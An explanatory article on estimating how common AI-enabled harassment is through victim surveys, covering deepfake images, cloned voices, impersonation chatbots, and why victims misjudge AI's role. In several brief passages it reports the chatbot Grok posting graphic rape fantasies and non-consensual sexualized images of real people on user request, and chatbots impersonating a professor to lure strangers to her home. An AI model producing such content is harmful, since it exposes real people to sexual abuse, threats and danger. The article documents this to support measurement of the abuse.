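# Measuring the real prevalence of AI-enabled harassment through victim surveys

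## What AI-enabled harassment is and how victim surveys count it

AI-enabled harassment is harassment or abuse in which generative AI made or altered the content, voice, identity or messages used against a person. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request. Researchers can estimate how common such abuse is through a victim survey, in which they ask a sample of people what others have done to them, whether or not they reported it. Governments have measured crime and violence against women this way for decades. Questions about AI are a recent addition, and victims may not know the answers, which is rarely a problem with questions about burglary. A person can be the target of a fake image for years without hearing of it, and someone who receives an abusive message often cannot tell whether a human or a program wrote it.

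### The main forms

The form of AI-enabled harassment that has drawn the most attention is the synthetic intimate image, a fake nude or sexual image of a real person. In 2023, schoolboys in Almendralejo, a town in southwestern Spain, used a "nudifying" app on photographs from girls' social media accounts and shared the results in chat groups. More than twenty girls came forward, and in 2024 a youth court sentenced 15 minors to a year's probation. Some synthetic intimate images are also deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to do or say something they did not. But a deepfake need not be sexual, and a perpetrator can make a synthetic intimate image with ordinary editing software instead of AI.

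Voice cloning needs only a sample of someone's speech. In January 2024 a recording circulated in Baltimore County, Maryland, in which a high school principal seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The principal received threats and went on leave. Police later charged the school's athletic director, who they said had made the recording with AI.

Impersonation accounts long predate AI, but chatbots can now hold conversations while posing as the victim. Federal prosecutors in Massachusetts charged a man who had given chatbots a university professor's name, address and personal details. The chatbots posed as her and invited strangers who chatted with them to her home.

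Machine-written abuse can arrive in large quantities. In July 2025, users of the social network X prompted its chatbot, Grok, to publish a series of graphic rape fantasies about a policy researcher in Minneapolis. Readers could tell that a machine had written the posts because they appeared under Grok's name. They would have had no such sign if a few hundred anonymous accounts had posted the same text.

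People also use fake images to make threats. A 16-year-old boy in Kentucky died by suicide after blackmailers sent him an AI-made nude image of himself in February 2025 and demanded $3,000.

These cases differ in what the perpetrator did as well as in the tool used. Making a fake image, sharing it and threatening to share it are separate acts. Someone may make an image and keep it, forward one that a stranger made, or threaten to publish one that does not exist. Image-based sexual abuse, the usual umbrella term, covers all of these, along with taking a real sexual image without consent. Survey questions are often narrower. The Sexual Violence Research Initiative's slides on technology-facilitated gender-based violence, *Measuring TFGBV* (2026), show one item from a World Health Organization (WHO) questionnaire for national surveys of violence against women. The item covers someone having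 "shared sexual photos or videos of you" without consent. A woman whose colleague made a fake and kept it would correctly answer no, and so would a woman who had only received threats. A woman whose face appears on another body has to decide whether the picture is "of" her.

### From sample to estimate

Police and hotline figures cannot measure prevalence, the share of a defined population harmed at least once in a defined period. They start with people who came forward, who may differ from those who stayed silent, and they depend on what the institution records. Canadian police flag violent incidents that involve technology, but the database leaves out conduct below the criminal threshold, such as some bullying (Berryhill and Fuentes, 2023, *Technology-Facilitated Violence against Women*). In Morocco, the national police classed at least 1 percent of reported cases of violence against women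 as committed with modern technology in 2020, and 2 percent in 2021. These are shares of reported cases, not of Moroccan women, and the increase could reflect more abuse, more reporting or more careful classification.

A survey starts instead from the population. Suppose researchers draw 2,000 adults at random from a national address register. The register is the sampling frame, the list or procedure from which they select people. The result is a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Many surveys of online abuse, however, use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, usually for payment.

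Each respondent then answers a screening question, such as "In the past 12 months, has anyone made, shared, or threatened to share a nude or sexual image of you without your consent, including a fake one?" The 12 months are the reference period. The wording is behavior-specific, meaning that it describes acts and avoids labels such as "harassment." WHO's *New brief highlights gaps and recommendations for improving violence data on women* (2026) supports this approach for sexual violence. It says questions about specific acts work better than broad ones because social norms can make some acts seem normal, and women then leave them out. Respondents who answer yes are then asked who did it, what they did, how often, and whether AI was involved.

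No sample matches the population exactly, so analysts weight the answers. If women under 25 make up 6 percent of adults but only 4 percent of respondents, each of them counts one and a half times. With *y* equal to 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and *w* for each person's weight, the estimate is

estimated prevalence = Σ *wy* / Σ *w*

Suppose this comes to 3 percent. Another random sample would have given a slightly different figure, and a 95 percent confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. The simplest formula gives 0.03 ± 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 2,000), or about 2.3 to 3.7 percent. Uneven weights make an estimate less stable, and if they raise its variance by half, the interval widens to between 2.1 and 3.9 percent.

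A survey large enough to measure the abuse can be much too small to measure AI's part in it, because the follow-up question about AI is answered by far fewer people. Three percent of 2,000 respondents is 60, and if 15 of them say that AI was involved, the AI share is 25 percent, with an interval of roughly 14 to 36 percent even before allowing for weighting.

A confidence interval accounts for random sampling error but not for wrong answers. Survey researchers assess wrong answers with two measures from medical testing. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a question records as cases, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it records as non-cases. The table uses invented counts for 10,000 people.

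| | True case | Not a case | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recorded as a case | 120 | 98 | 218 |
| Recorded as no case | 80 | 9,702 | 9,782 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is 120 out of 200, or 60 percent, and specificity is 9,702 out of 9,800, or 99 percent. Missed cases lower the estimate and false positives raise it. In this table they nearly cancel by chance, so the survey estimate is 2.2 percent when true prevalence is 2 percent. But 98 of the 218 people recorded as victims were not victims, so 45 percent of the answers about perpetrators, platforms and AI would come from people who had not experienced the abuse. An analyst who knows the sensitivity and specificity can calculate the true prevalence, but both are hard to determine in surveys of AI-enabled harassment.

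### The chain from event to report

A survey counts a case of AI-enabled harassment only if the victim learns of it, recognizes that AI was involved, recalls it as falling within the reference period, and discloses it to the researchers. The survey's sensitivity depends on how often all four happen.

All the figures in this example are invented. Of 10,000 adults, 300 were the subject of a sexual image made with AI in the past year, so true prevalence is 3 percent. If 40 percent of the 300 find out, 120 remain. If 70 percent of those recognize that AI made the image, 84 remain. If 85 percent of those remember the event and date it correctly, about 71 remain, and if 80 percent of those are willing to say so, the survey records 57.

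0.03 × 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.0057

The survey estimate would be 0.57 percent, about a fifth of the true prevalence. The procedure's overall sensitivity is 0.19, the product of the four rates after the first figure. Each rate applies only to people who passed the previous step, so multiplying rates from four studies of different people is unreliable. For instance, someone who learned of an image through a blackmail threat probably remembers it better than someone who heard a rumor.

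Even if perfect privacy and perfectly trained interviewers brought disclosure to 100 percent, the estimate would rise only to 0.71 percent. It would rise to 1.4 percent if every target knew about the image, but no questionnaire can make that happen. Berryhill and Fuentes mention this gap, noting that someone can share a woman's image online while she is offline and doesn't know about it. They also describe how surveys can miss victims at later stages. A woman who shares her phone with an abuser may not dare to answer truthfully, and women who have left online spaces because of abuse are harder to reach with an online survey.

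Unlike the other failures, a failure to recognize AI removes victims from the AI count but not from the total. The 36 people in the example who knew of the image but did not identify it as AI-made are still victims of image-based sexual abuse and can still answer yes to the screening question. There is little evidence on how often victims make this mistake, or how often they make the opposite one and attribute a real or hand-edited picture to AI.

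The chain affects making, sharing and threatening differently. A threat normally reaches its target, while an image can be made in secret. If the chance of learning about a threat is 95 percent and the other rates stay the same, the survey picks up 45 percent of threats that involve AI-made images, but only 19 percent of the images made. If 3 percent of people have actually had such an image made of them and 0.5 percent have received such a threat, the survey would show 0.57 percent and 0.23 percent. Making would then appear about two and a half times as common as threats, when it is really six times as common.

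All these losses lower the estimate, but false positives raise it, as when a respondent places an event from 14 months ago in the past 12 or misreads the question. When the abuse is very rare, even a few such answers matter, so having many reasons for undercounting does not prove that a given survey's figure is too low.

### Quantities that headlines confuse

Several different numbers can measure how much AI-enabled harassment there is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one could observe a year of image-based sexual abuse among 10,000 adults without error.

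| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Prevalence of the abuse | 500 people, or 5% |
| Prevalence of abuse involving AI | 150 people, or 1.5% |
| AI share | 150 of 500 victims, or 30% |
| Number of incidents | 1,250 |
| Extra victims because of AI | between 0 and 150 |

The most common mistake is to read the AI share as a prevalence, so that "30 percent of victims say AI was involved" becomes "30 percent of people have experienced AI-enabled harassment." Readers could make a similar mistake with an online survey that Berryhill and Fuentes describe, run by two British advocacy groups. In it, 38 percent of women respondents had experienced online abuse in the months before the Covid-19 pandemic, and 27 percent of those women said that it had increased during the pandemic. The women who reported an increase were therefore about 10 percent of all the women who answered, not 27 percent. The AI share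 can also rise without any increase in the number of people who suffer AI-enabled abuse, if other kinds of abuse become less common.

The number of incidents can rise without any change in prevalence. If a harasser uses a chatbot to send one woman a thousand insults where he would once have typed twenty, the number of messages rises fiftyfold, but prevalence stays the same because she was already a victim. Much of the harm of machine-written abuse comes from its volume, so a survey that reports only prevalence will miss most of the change. The share of people who have witnessed abuse is also a separate measure from the share who have been victims of it. *Tracking Countries' Efforts on Technology-Facilitated Violence against Women and Girls* (Diallo, 2025) reports that 38 percent of women worldwide have experienced online violence and that 85 percent of women online have witnessed it.

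Many policy arguments depend on how much abuse would not have occurred without AI. This is the difference between the actual prevalence of abuse and what it would be if these tools did not exist and everything else were the same. A survey measures only the actual prevalence. Some of the 150 people in the table would have become victims anyway, because the perpetrator would have used editing software, leaked a real photograph or sent threats with no image at all. Others became targets only because an app made the abuse quick and free. Victims cannot tell which group they belong to, because that depends on what the perpetrator would have done without AI. If AI neither triggered nor displaced abuse that did not involve it, the number of extra victims is between zero and 150, and a larger sample would not narrow that range. Narrowing it requires comparing, for instance, places or periods that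 differ in access to the tools but in little else.

### How far common definitions have come

International work on definitions concerns a broader category, technology-facilitated violence against women. In November 2022 UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, convened 29 participants from 26 organizations to propose a shared definition. UN Women set out the definition in a July 2023 issue brief. It covers any act "committed, assisted, aggravated or amplified" by information and communications technologies or other digital tools that causes or is likely to cause harm. The harm can be physical, sexual, psychological, social, political or economic, or an infringement of rights and freedoms.

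The definition deliberately names no current forms of abuse, so that it will still apply as technology changes. It covers every form described above when the target is a woman or girl, but it treats AI as one more digital tool, so a survey that follows it will not separate AI-enabled abuse from abuse by text message or GPS tracker. It also leaves out the Maryland principal, the Minneapolis researcher and the boy in Kentucky. UN Women notes that "gender-based violence" can replace "violence against women" in the definition, which would include men attacked because of their gender, but not everyone attacked with a fake image.

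The lack of a common measure shows in the range UN publications have given for the scale of the problem, 16 to 58 percent. In October 2022, UN Women's *Accelerating Efforts to Tackle Online and Technology-Facilitated Violence against Women and Girls* attributed the range to "one global report." Two months later, Rafin's slides, *Technology-Facilitated Violence against Women*, presented it as the range of prevalence in national survey data. The 2023 issue brief and Diallo's 2025 report also call it national data.

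The range comes from Hicks (2021), *Global evidence on the prevalence and impact of online gender-based violence (OGBV)*, a rapid review for the British government. It is not a range of national figures. Hicks listed five surveys, described them as a selection, and warned that they were hard to compare.

| Respondents | What they reported | How researchers found them | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| US women, 18 and over | Online sexual harassment | Weighted, representative sample | 16% |
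| Women aged 18–65 in five African cities | Online gender-based violence | Convenience sample, face to face | 28% |
| Indian college women aged 19–23 | Online sexual harassment | Anonymous survey of college students | 31% |
| Girls and young women in 180 countries | Online abuse | Link on two organizations' social media | 52% |
| Girls and women aged 15–25 in 22 countries | Harassment on social media | Survey firms' existing pools | 58% |

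Only the bottom of the range, 16 percent, is a nationally representative figure. The top, 58 percent, is an average across 22 countries and covers only the young. The US survey, by the Pew Research Center, gives some idea of how much of the gap comes from method. Of the American women surveyed, 16 percent reported online sexual harassment and 38 percent reported online harassment of any kind. Among those under 35, 33 percent reported online sexual harassment. Changing either the definition or the age group therefore closes a good part of the gap to 58 percent without any difference between countries. None of the definitions that Hicks records for the five surveys mentions AI.

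National surveys that ask about fewer kinds of behavior also produce figures well outside the range. Berryhill and Fuentes cite a 2019 Albanian survey in which 1.4 percent of women said that someone other than their husband or boyfriend had sent or shown them sexual pictures that upset them. Mexico's statistics institute asked internet users aged 12 and over about 13 situations and found that 22.8 percent of women had experienced cyberharassment. A survey that asks about 13 situations will produce a higher figure than one that asks about a single situation, even if women in both countries have the same experiences. Most of the national surveys of violence against women that Berryhill and Fuentes reviewed had room for only one to three questions about technology.

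Member states agree on statistical standards through the UN Statistical Commission. At its 55th session, in 2024, the Commission asked UN Women, WHO and the UN Population Fund to consult on, test and pilot a framework for internationally comparable measures. UN Women's slides, *Technology-facilitated Violence against Women* (2025), set out a nine-step roadmap for 2025 to 2028. The steps include an expert group, regional consultations, a draft, a global consultation and a pilot, and the last is endorsement. The slides describe survey measures in this field as "still nascent" and in need of testing to avoid underestimation.

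As of late 2026 the framework is still in development. UN Women's *Progress towards a statistical framework for measuring technology-facilitated violence against women* (2026), a concept note for a meeting that March, names deepfake videos among the new forms of abuse. It does not settle which indicators to adopt, how to treat violence that moves between online and offline, or how slow statistical systems can keep up with new kinds of abuse. In April a WHO presentation still called the 2022 definition "proposed," and in September WHO asked for further work on accurate ways to measure technology-facilitated sexual violence. The UN Statistical Commission's *Report on the fifty-seventh session* (2026) includes a provisional agenda for the next session, in February 2027, that has no item on gender statistics. UN Women's *Overview* of its gender-data program, also from 2026, describes measuring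 this violence by globally agreed standards as something countries "will be able to" do.

Survey designers can already draw on the 19 validated questionnaires collected in Innovations for Poverty Action's *Understanding and Measuring Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence (TF-GBV)* (2026), though most come from high-income countries. WHO has begun to treat technology as a "modality," a means of committing a known kind of violence, and has placed questions about it within the existing sections on partner violence, sexual violence and harassment. This keeps threats by text message in the same count as threats in person. But there is no separate category for AI, so a country that wants to know what share of the violence involves AI will have to write its own follow-up question.

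## What victims can know about AI's part in their abuse

Respondents can answer a follow-up question about AI only from what they know or believe. People can usually tell whether a sexual image of them is fake, but they often cannot tell what software produced it, even when they have seen it. Their AI attribution, meaning their judgment of whether AI played a part, can therefore be wrong whether they answer yes or no.

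### What the target can observe

*Living a lifelong sentence* (El Atillah, 2023) reports that Noelle Martin was 18 when she found pornographic pictures of herself online. She did not remember taking them, and the face was hers but the body was not. Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed 15 victims in Australia in 2024 for *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, and some of them reasoned the same way. One described "my head on pornographic pictures." A mismatched body is good evidence that a picture is fake, but it doesn't show that AI was used, because anyone with ordinary editing software can put a head on another body. The study's definition covered both AI and other digital tools, so it did not separate the two methods.

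Some pictures are partly real. One of the ten perpetrators in the same study started with real sexual images of a woman and altered some of them to look worse. A woman who recognizes the original photograph may not notice that it was altered, or may not think of the result as fake.

Victims who do know which tool the perpetrator used have often learned it from evidence outside the picture. Le and Döring (2026), in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, analyzed 134 Reddit posts on the subject. In one, a woman worked out what her partner had done after noticing repeated visits to "nudify" websites on his computer. Sultana, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women*, interviewed a woman who knew the tool because she and her boyfriend had used it together, making kissing videos for fun with an app called Luma. After they broke up and she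 married, he sent the videos to her husband.

Cara Hunter, a politician in Northern Ireland, had to investigate for herself when a fake sexual video of her spread shortly before an election. The police said they lacked the technology and expertise, and she later told the BBC that they had been sympathetic but had no suitable law to apply. According to an interview in the AI Incident Database, Hunter put screenshots into reverse image search engines and found the original video, with another woman's face. This proved that someone had replaced the face, which in a moving video points strongly to AI. The same search is less useful for a nudified holiday photograph, because it would lead back to the original photograph and the victim would still not know which tool had removed the clothes.

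AI's part is easiest to see when the perpetrator uses a chatbot in public. On X, a user can ask Grok in a reply to alter someone's photograph, and Grok posts the result in the same thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined about 50,000 conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok made an image. About 3 percent produced a sexualized image of a real person without consent. Anyone who finds such a thread can read the request and see which program answered it. But private individuals made up 22.7 percent of the targets, and they may have no reason to look. The evidence can also disappear. The researchers could not retrieve the images for 1,436 of the conversations, probably because users had deleted them or X had removed them.

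People whose voices are cloned know that they never said the words in the recording. The Baltimore County principal could be sure that he had not made the remarks in his case, but he could not have told by listening whether someone had cloned his voice, spliced old recordings together or done an impression.

Impersonation accounts are harder to judge because the target is not part of the conversation. One woman in the Australian interviews began getting messages about an account in her name that mixed her own pictures with images of her face on another woman's naked body. One perpetrator ran fake profiles of his former partner on three dating apps. The target may see the profile, but only the strangers who write to it see the replies, and even they may not know whether a person or a chatbot is answering.

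A recipient of written threats sees only the words, and neither stock phrases nor fluent, personal messages are a reliable sign of AI. Blackmailers used stock phrases before chatbots were common. *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024), by the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, covers reports from 2020 to 2023 about people who blackmailed children with sexual images. It found some threats repeated word for word in four or more reports, as if the blackmailers were following a script. Both people and language models can write fluent, personal messages.

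One woman told Flynn and colleagues that a friend had threatened to make naked pictures of her, boasting that he could edit a photo and no one would know. She could report the threat accurately, but no picture existed yet, AI-made or otherwise.

### Images the target never learns of

In most accounts of how victims found out, someone else told them. Most of the Australian victims heard from the perpetrator or from family or friends. One received an email from a stranger she has never identified, with a link to a website showing an image of her. *We were all Deepfaked* (Coyle, 2026) reports that Cally-Jane Beech, a former contestant on the television show *Love Island*, learned of a fake nude when someone messaged her about it. The poet Helen Mort heard about manipulated images of herself from a friend in 2021, according to *Author Helen Mort discusses her experience of deepfake image abuse*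 (Linnecar, 2026).

Others find out by accident. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, includes the case of a teacher who found sexual deepfakes of herself on a student's phone. She was looking through it because the student had secretly taken photographs up other teachers' skirts, and she might otherwise never have had a reason to look.

The Reddit posts include many discoveries of this kind. Bystanders wrote 45.5 percent of the posts, victims 32.1 percent and perpetrators 22.4 percent. The bystanders had found images on a shared laptop, in a boyfriend's recently deleted photos or in a folder on a brother's computer. One woman found that her partner had made sexual images of former partners, acquaintances and a mutual friend, and she did not know whether to tell them. A man who had made such images of a woman he knew wrote that he had not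 kept or shared them and was afraid an apology would hurt her. If that is true and he never tells her, she will not know about the images and will answer no to any survey question about them.

These percentages describe people who post on Reddit, and Le and Döring did not screen for invented stories. The percentages cannot show what share of targets never find out about the abuse. Interviews with victims cannot show this either, because people have to know about the abuse to volunteer.

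Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) faced the same problem in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, a survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries. In mid-2023, 2.2 percent of respondents said they had been victims of deepfake pornography. The researchers urged caution about this figure because many victims may not know that the images exist. Someone who makes an image for sexual gratification, or to practice using the software, has no need to tell the person in it, and people who trade images in closed groups on Discord or Reddit can hide them from the people shown. In 2024, South Korean police uncovered large networks on the messaging app Telegram devoted to making sexual images of women and children.

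Surveys may also misrepresent who the victims are, because some people never learn that they were targeted. In the ten-country survey, 1.6 percent of men and 0.7 percent of women said someone had made deepfake pornography of them. Yet 80.9 percent of the targets in the Grok study appeared to be women, as did most of the victims on Reddit. Umbach and colleagues suggest that sexual blackmail, which other research has found to be more common among men, may explain part of the difference. If so, surveys miss more female victims than male ones, because blackmail alerts victims to images they might otherwise never discover. But the comparison is rough, because the survey and the two online studies cover different people and years.

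Researchers have to look for unknown victims in other ways, such as surveys of perpetrators and audits of the sites where images circulate.

### How well people recognize AI-made material

Researchers have often tested whether people can tell AI-made material from real material. Participants typically judge one item at a time as real or fake. If half the items are fake, guessing gives an accuracy of 50 percent.

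The broadest meta-analysis, by Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants. The preprint, *As good as chance*, gives these results:

| Material | Pooled accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Results combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% | 18 |
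| Text | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% | 15 |
| All | 55.5% | 48.9–62.1% | 67 |

Every interval includes 50 percent, so the data are consistent with guessing. The interval for audio is wide enough to be consistent with fairly good detection too. These results are out of date, because the search ended in October 2024 and image, voice and text generators have improved since.

A newer meta-analysis, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), covers only still images of faces. It combined 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found an accuracy of 56.1 percent, slightly but reliably better than chance. Participants judged real faces more accurately than fake ones, so they mistook fakes for real faces more often than the reverse.

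Experiments on how well people can distinguish real photographs from the output of recent image generators have produced very different results. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 adults averaged 85.2 percent accuracy on a mix of real photographs and portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people averaged 54 percent on real photographs and Midjourney images.

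The choice of images probably explains much of the gap, since Pavão deliberately picked difficult cases. In the portrait experiment, two thirds of the image pool was AI-made, so a participant who always answered "AI" could expect to score about 67 percent if the trials matched the pool. The 85 percent result is still well above that, and it is too high to support a general claim that people cannot recognize AI images. But the task may not stay this easy. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a paper on synthetic legal evidence, describes a 2025 experiment with landscapes, buildings and interiors in which people did much worse on images from more advanced generators.

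Accuracy also varied widely between people. Among Kim and Kim's participants who used phones, it fell by about 0.6 percentage points for each year of age, or some 24 points between the ages of 20 and 60. The decline was less than half as steep among those who used computers. If victims judge their own cases with similar accuracy, a survey could find age differences in AI-enabled harassment partly because older victims are worse at telling whether AI was used.

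### Why a victim is not like a test participant

Participants in these experiments look at strangers. In the portrait study, the clues they mentioned most often were texture, a painting-like appearance and intuition. A victim can instead rely on her memory of whether she ever posed for such a picture, and she may notice that the body lacks a scar she has. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review of 40 studies, lists familiarity with the person shown among the factors that affect accuracy. An accuracy of 54 percent, or even 85 percent, therefore probably understates how well victims recognize fakes of themselves.

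Memory does not help a victim tell an AI-made fake from a hand-edited one. The recent experiments (Kim and Kim; Pavão) do not measure this ability either, because they compared AI images with photographs and included no fakes made by hand in ordinary editing software. A participant with a perfect score might still mistake a Photoshop composite for AI. This is the most important gap in the evidence for a survey that asks victims about AI.

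Victims also tend to have less information than test participants, who have the item in front of them and know that some items are fake. A victim may see an image for a few seconds on someone else's phone, or only hear a friend describe it. One of the Australian victims said people had passed her image around by AirDrop, which sends files directly between nearby Apple devices. Other victims may have the image but not want to study it. A woman in the Bangladeshi interviews said she could not tell whether upsetting images online were edited, did not always have the "head space" to check, and knew of no tools for doing so.

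How the image was made may not matter much to the victim. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues argue in *Position* that technical research on deepfakes concentrates on authenticity and largely ignores sexual images made without consent. Women in Bangladesh described how a sexual deepfake could ruin a woman's reputation even when people knew it was fake. Such a victim has good reason to want the image taken down, but much less reason to find out which program made it. "Don't know" may then be the most accurate answer she can give about AI, so a survey has to allow for it.

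### Overlooking AI and blaming it wrongly

Victims who do not know what AI can do are likely to overlook its part in their abuse, and will probably blame ordinary editing for a deepfake. An aid worker who had traveled widely in Bangladesh told Sultana and colleagues that people there had for years manipulated images to harm others, but that most did not know deepfakes could exist. In the ten-country survey, only 28.1 percent of respondents knew even a little about deepfake pornography, and in France more than half had never heard of it. The survey dates from 2023, so victims may make this mistake less often now.

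Wider awareness could encourage the opposite error, in which victims attribute images to AI that were made without it. Martin found her pictures several years before people began making deepfakes in late 2017, so someone must have made them with other tools. El Atillah nevertheless told her story in an article about AI. The Persistent added "AI Is Enabling It" to the headline of *A New Movement Wants to Silence Women In Public Life*. One of that article's main figures is that 12 percent of the women surveyed had had personal images shared without their consent, but this includes real photographs and does not measure the use of AI. Neither article shows that victims misjudge their own cases, but people who read such coverage may come to assume that any fake image was made with AI.

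Blackmail cases give more direct evidence that a "fake" does not always involve AI. About 31 percent of the reports that Thorn studied contained information on how the blackmailer had obtained the images. In 11 percent of those, the child had been threatened with fake or inauthentic images. A few involved face swaps or AI, but most were pictures of someone else. A blackmailer would threaten to send a child's ordinary photograph with a faceless nude and claim that the child had sent both. A victim who correctly said that the nude was not of them could still be mistaken in calling it a deepfake. The reports are from 2020 to 2023, and the proportions may have changed as nudify apps spread.

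Victims can also mistake a real image for a fake. Someone whose partner filmed them secretly or while they slept won't remember being filmed, and may conclude that the video is AI-made. The South Korean student's phone held both covert photographs and deepfakes, so a teacher who found a picture of herself there could easily have misclassified it. This error is plausible, but there is little evidence on how often it happens.

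Finally, some victims may know that an image is real and call it fake to limit the shame. Thorn accepted victims' accounts at face value, but noted that some children who had sent images might expect less judgment if they said someone had hacked or deepfaked them. On Reddit, a man wrote that blackmailers had used AI-made sexual videos of his cousin. Some commenters suspected the videos were real and asked why the cousin would panic if they were fake. His panic does not show that they were real, because a convincing fake can do the same damage and he was afraid of what his family would think. People have less reason to lie in an anonymous survey than to their relatives, but they may repeat a story they have already told at home.

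For each form of abuse, the table below gives the most likely error in a victim's report of AI use. The ratings describe the evidence for the direction of the error, since there is hardly any evidence on its size.

| Form of abuse | Likely error in reports of AI use | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fake sexual image that the target has seen | Either direction: victims may credit AI with hand-edited images or overlook it | Weak: interviews, but no test of AI against hand editing |
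| Sexual deepfake video that the target has seen | Probably small, with some victims overlooking AI | Weak: individual cases |
| Image kept private or traded in a closed group | Too low, because the target reports nothing | Strong: follows from the target's ignorance, and many accounts show chance discovery |
| Image that Grok posts in a public thread | Small if the target finds the thread, otherwise too low | Moderate: the threads show AI's part, but not how many targets see them |
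| Blackmail with a supposedly fake image | Too high when the image is of someone else, too low when a victim takes an AI-made image for ordinary editing | Moderate for the first error, from 2020–2023 reports; weak for the second |
| Real image that the victim believes or says is fake | Too high | Weak: plausible motives and suspicions |
| Cloned voice | Unclear | Weak: older listening tests and individual cases |
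| Impersonation account run by a chatbot | Too low, because the target does not see the conversations | Weak: individual cases |
| Machine-written threats and insults | Probably too low, because recipients may assume a human author | Weak: older reading tests, not studies of victims |

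## Asking what happened and when

One reason to ask about acts before technology is that people can often say what someone did to them even when they cannot tell which tool that person used. Another is that people report far more abuse when a question describes it than when it only names it, as researchers studying rape found.

### Describing an act or naming it

*The Sexual Victimization of College Women* (Fisher, Cullen and Turner, 2000) compared two telephone surveys from early 1997. In both, female interviewers from the same firm questioned women drawn at random from the same national list of American students about the period "since school began in fall 1996." In the main survey, 4,446 women answered behavior-specific questions. One asked whether anyone had made them have sexual intercourse "by using force or threatening to harm you," and then explained what intercourse meant. In the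 comparison survey, 4,432 women answered screening questions from the US government's National Crime Victimization Survey. These ask about attacks and threats, with short prompts such as "rape, attempted rape, or other types of sexual attack."

In both surveys, a woman who said yes to a screening question then answered a detailed set of questions called an incident report. The researchers classified each event using only that report.

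| Type of incident | Behavior-specific questions | Crime-survey questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completed rape | 1.7% (74 women) | 0.16% (7 women) |
| Attempted rape | 1.1% (49 women) | 0.18% (8 women) |
| Threat of rape | 0.31% (14 women) | 0.07% (3 women) |

The word "rape" accounts for only part of the difference. For each incident, interviewers in the main survey asked whether the woman considered it a rape. Of the 86 incidents the researchers classified as completed rape, the women said yes for 40, no for 42 and "don't know" for four. A question that relied on the word alone would therefore have missed about half. But 40 is more than four times the nine completed rapes in the comparison survey, so many women there probably failed to mention events they themselves would have called rape. The detailed questions in the main survey may have helped women remember. Interviewers had also told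 them beforehand that the person responsible could be a boyfriend, a professor or a relative, and that they could have been asleep or drunk at the time.

The surveys differed in more than question wording, however. Fisher (2004) notes in *Measuring Rape Against Women* that women in the main survey had received a letter about "unwanted sexual experiences," while the letter for the other survey referred to criminal victimization. The main survey also had more screening questions about sexual acts and a different incident report, and its interviews took twice as long. The tenfold difference in completed rape is the combined effect of all these changes, so rewriting a single question would likely produce a smaller gain.

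Critics of behavior-specific questions have argued that they are too broad and count conduct that is not rape. The incident reports show why a yes to a screening question is not enough to classify an incident as rape. Of the 325 incidents women reported in answer to the screening questions about rape, the researchers classified 90 as completed, attempted or threatened rape and 155 as other kinds of sexual victimization. They could not classify the remaining 80 because the women could not recall enough, did not know or would not say. Screening questions about other acts identified another 109 rapes, attempts and threats. Surveys therefore need screening questions that cover a wide range of acts, and later questions to classify the incidents reported.

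"Deepfake" is a worse term to use in a survey question than "rape" because many people do not know the word. A woman who has never heard it may still know that a classmate put her face on a naked body.

### One survey, two very different figures

The ten-country survey by Umbach and colleagues shows how much the prevalence estimate depends on how a survey moves from a broad question to a narrow one. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 16,693 adults online in May and June 2023, and the researchers published the results in two papers. The second paper, *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025), reports the answers to five questions, each asking whether a specific behavior had happened to respondents since they turned 18.

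| What someone had done | Share of adults |
|---|---:|
| Threatened to post, send or show a nude or sexual image of them | 14.5% |
| Photographed or filmed a nude or sexual image of them without permission | 14.2% |
| Posted, sent or showed such an image without permission | 12.3% |
| Stolen such an image from a device or online account | 9.7% |
| Created an image, without permission, with their face or body digitally altered to look nude or sexual | 8.0% |
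| At least one of these | 22.6% |

The 2024 paper by Umbach and colleagues describes two further questions put to people who reported digitally altered images. It found that 1.2 percent of adults (95 percent confidence interval 0.9 to 1.5 percent) said someone had made deepfake pornography of them. Out of every 1,000 adults, 80 said someone had made an altered sexual image of them, but only 12 still counted as having had a deepfake made after the two further questions.

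| Question | Who stayed in | Who dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone create a digitally altered nude or sexual image of you? | 80 in 1,000 | People who said no, did not know about the image or preferred not to say |
| Was it a video? | People who said yes | Anyone with only still images, including images made with AI |
| Was the video a deepfake? | 12 in 1,000 | People who said no, rightly or wrongly, did not know or preferred not to say |

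The gap between 8.0 and 1.2 percent therefore has at least three causes. The first is the difference between photographs and video. A nudify app needs only a photograph and usually produces another one, so its victims would have dropped out of the count at the second question even if they knew which app the perpetrator had used. The second is the difference between AI and other editing, since the 8.0 percent includes images made by hand in ordinary software. The third is respondents' uncertainty and error. The researchers counted only people who answered yes to the last question, and they acknowledge that they may have missed victims who were unsure or wrongly said no.

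The main results do not divide the 68 people among these groups, so the survey cannot show how many adults had been the subject of an AI-made sexual image. If everyone answered the first question correctly and nobody wrongly called a video a deepfake, between 1.2 and 8.0 percent of adults knew of such an image of themselves. A question about AI that also covered photographs would have narrowed that range.

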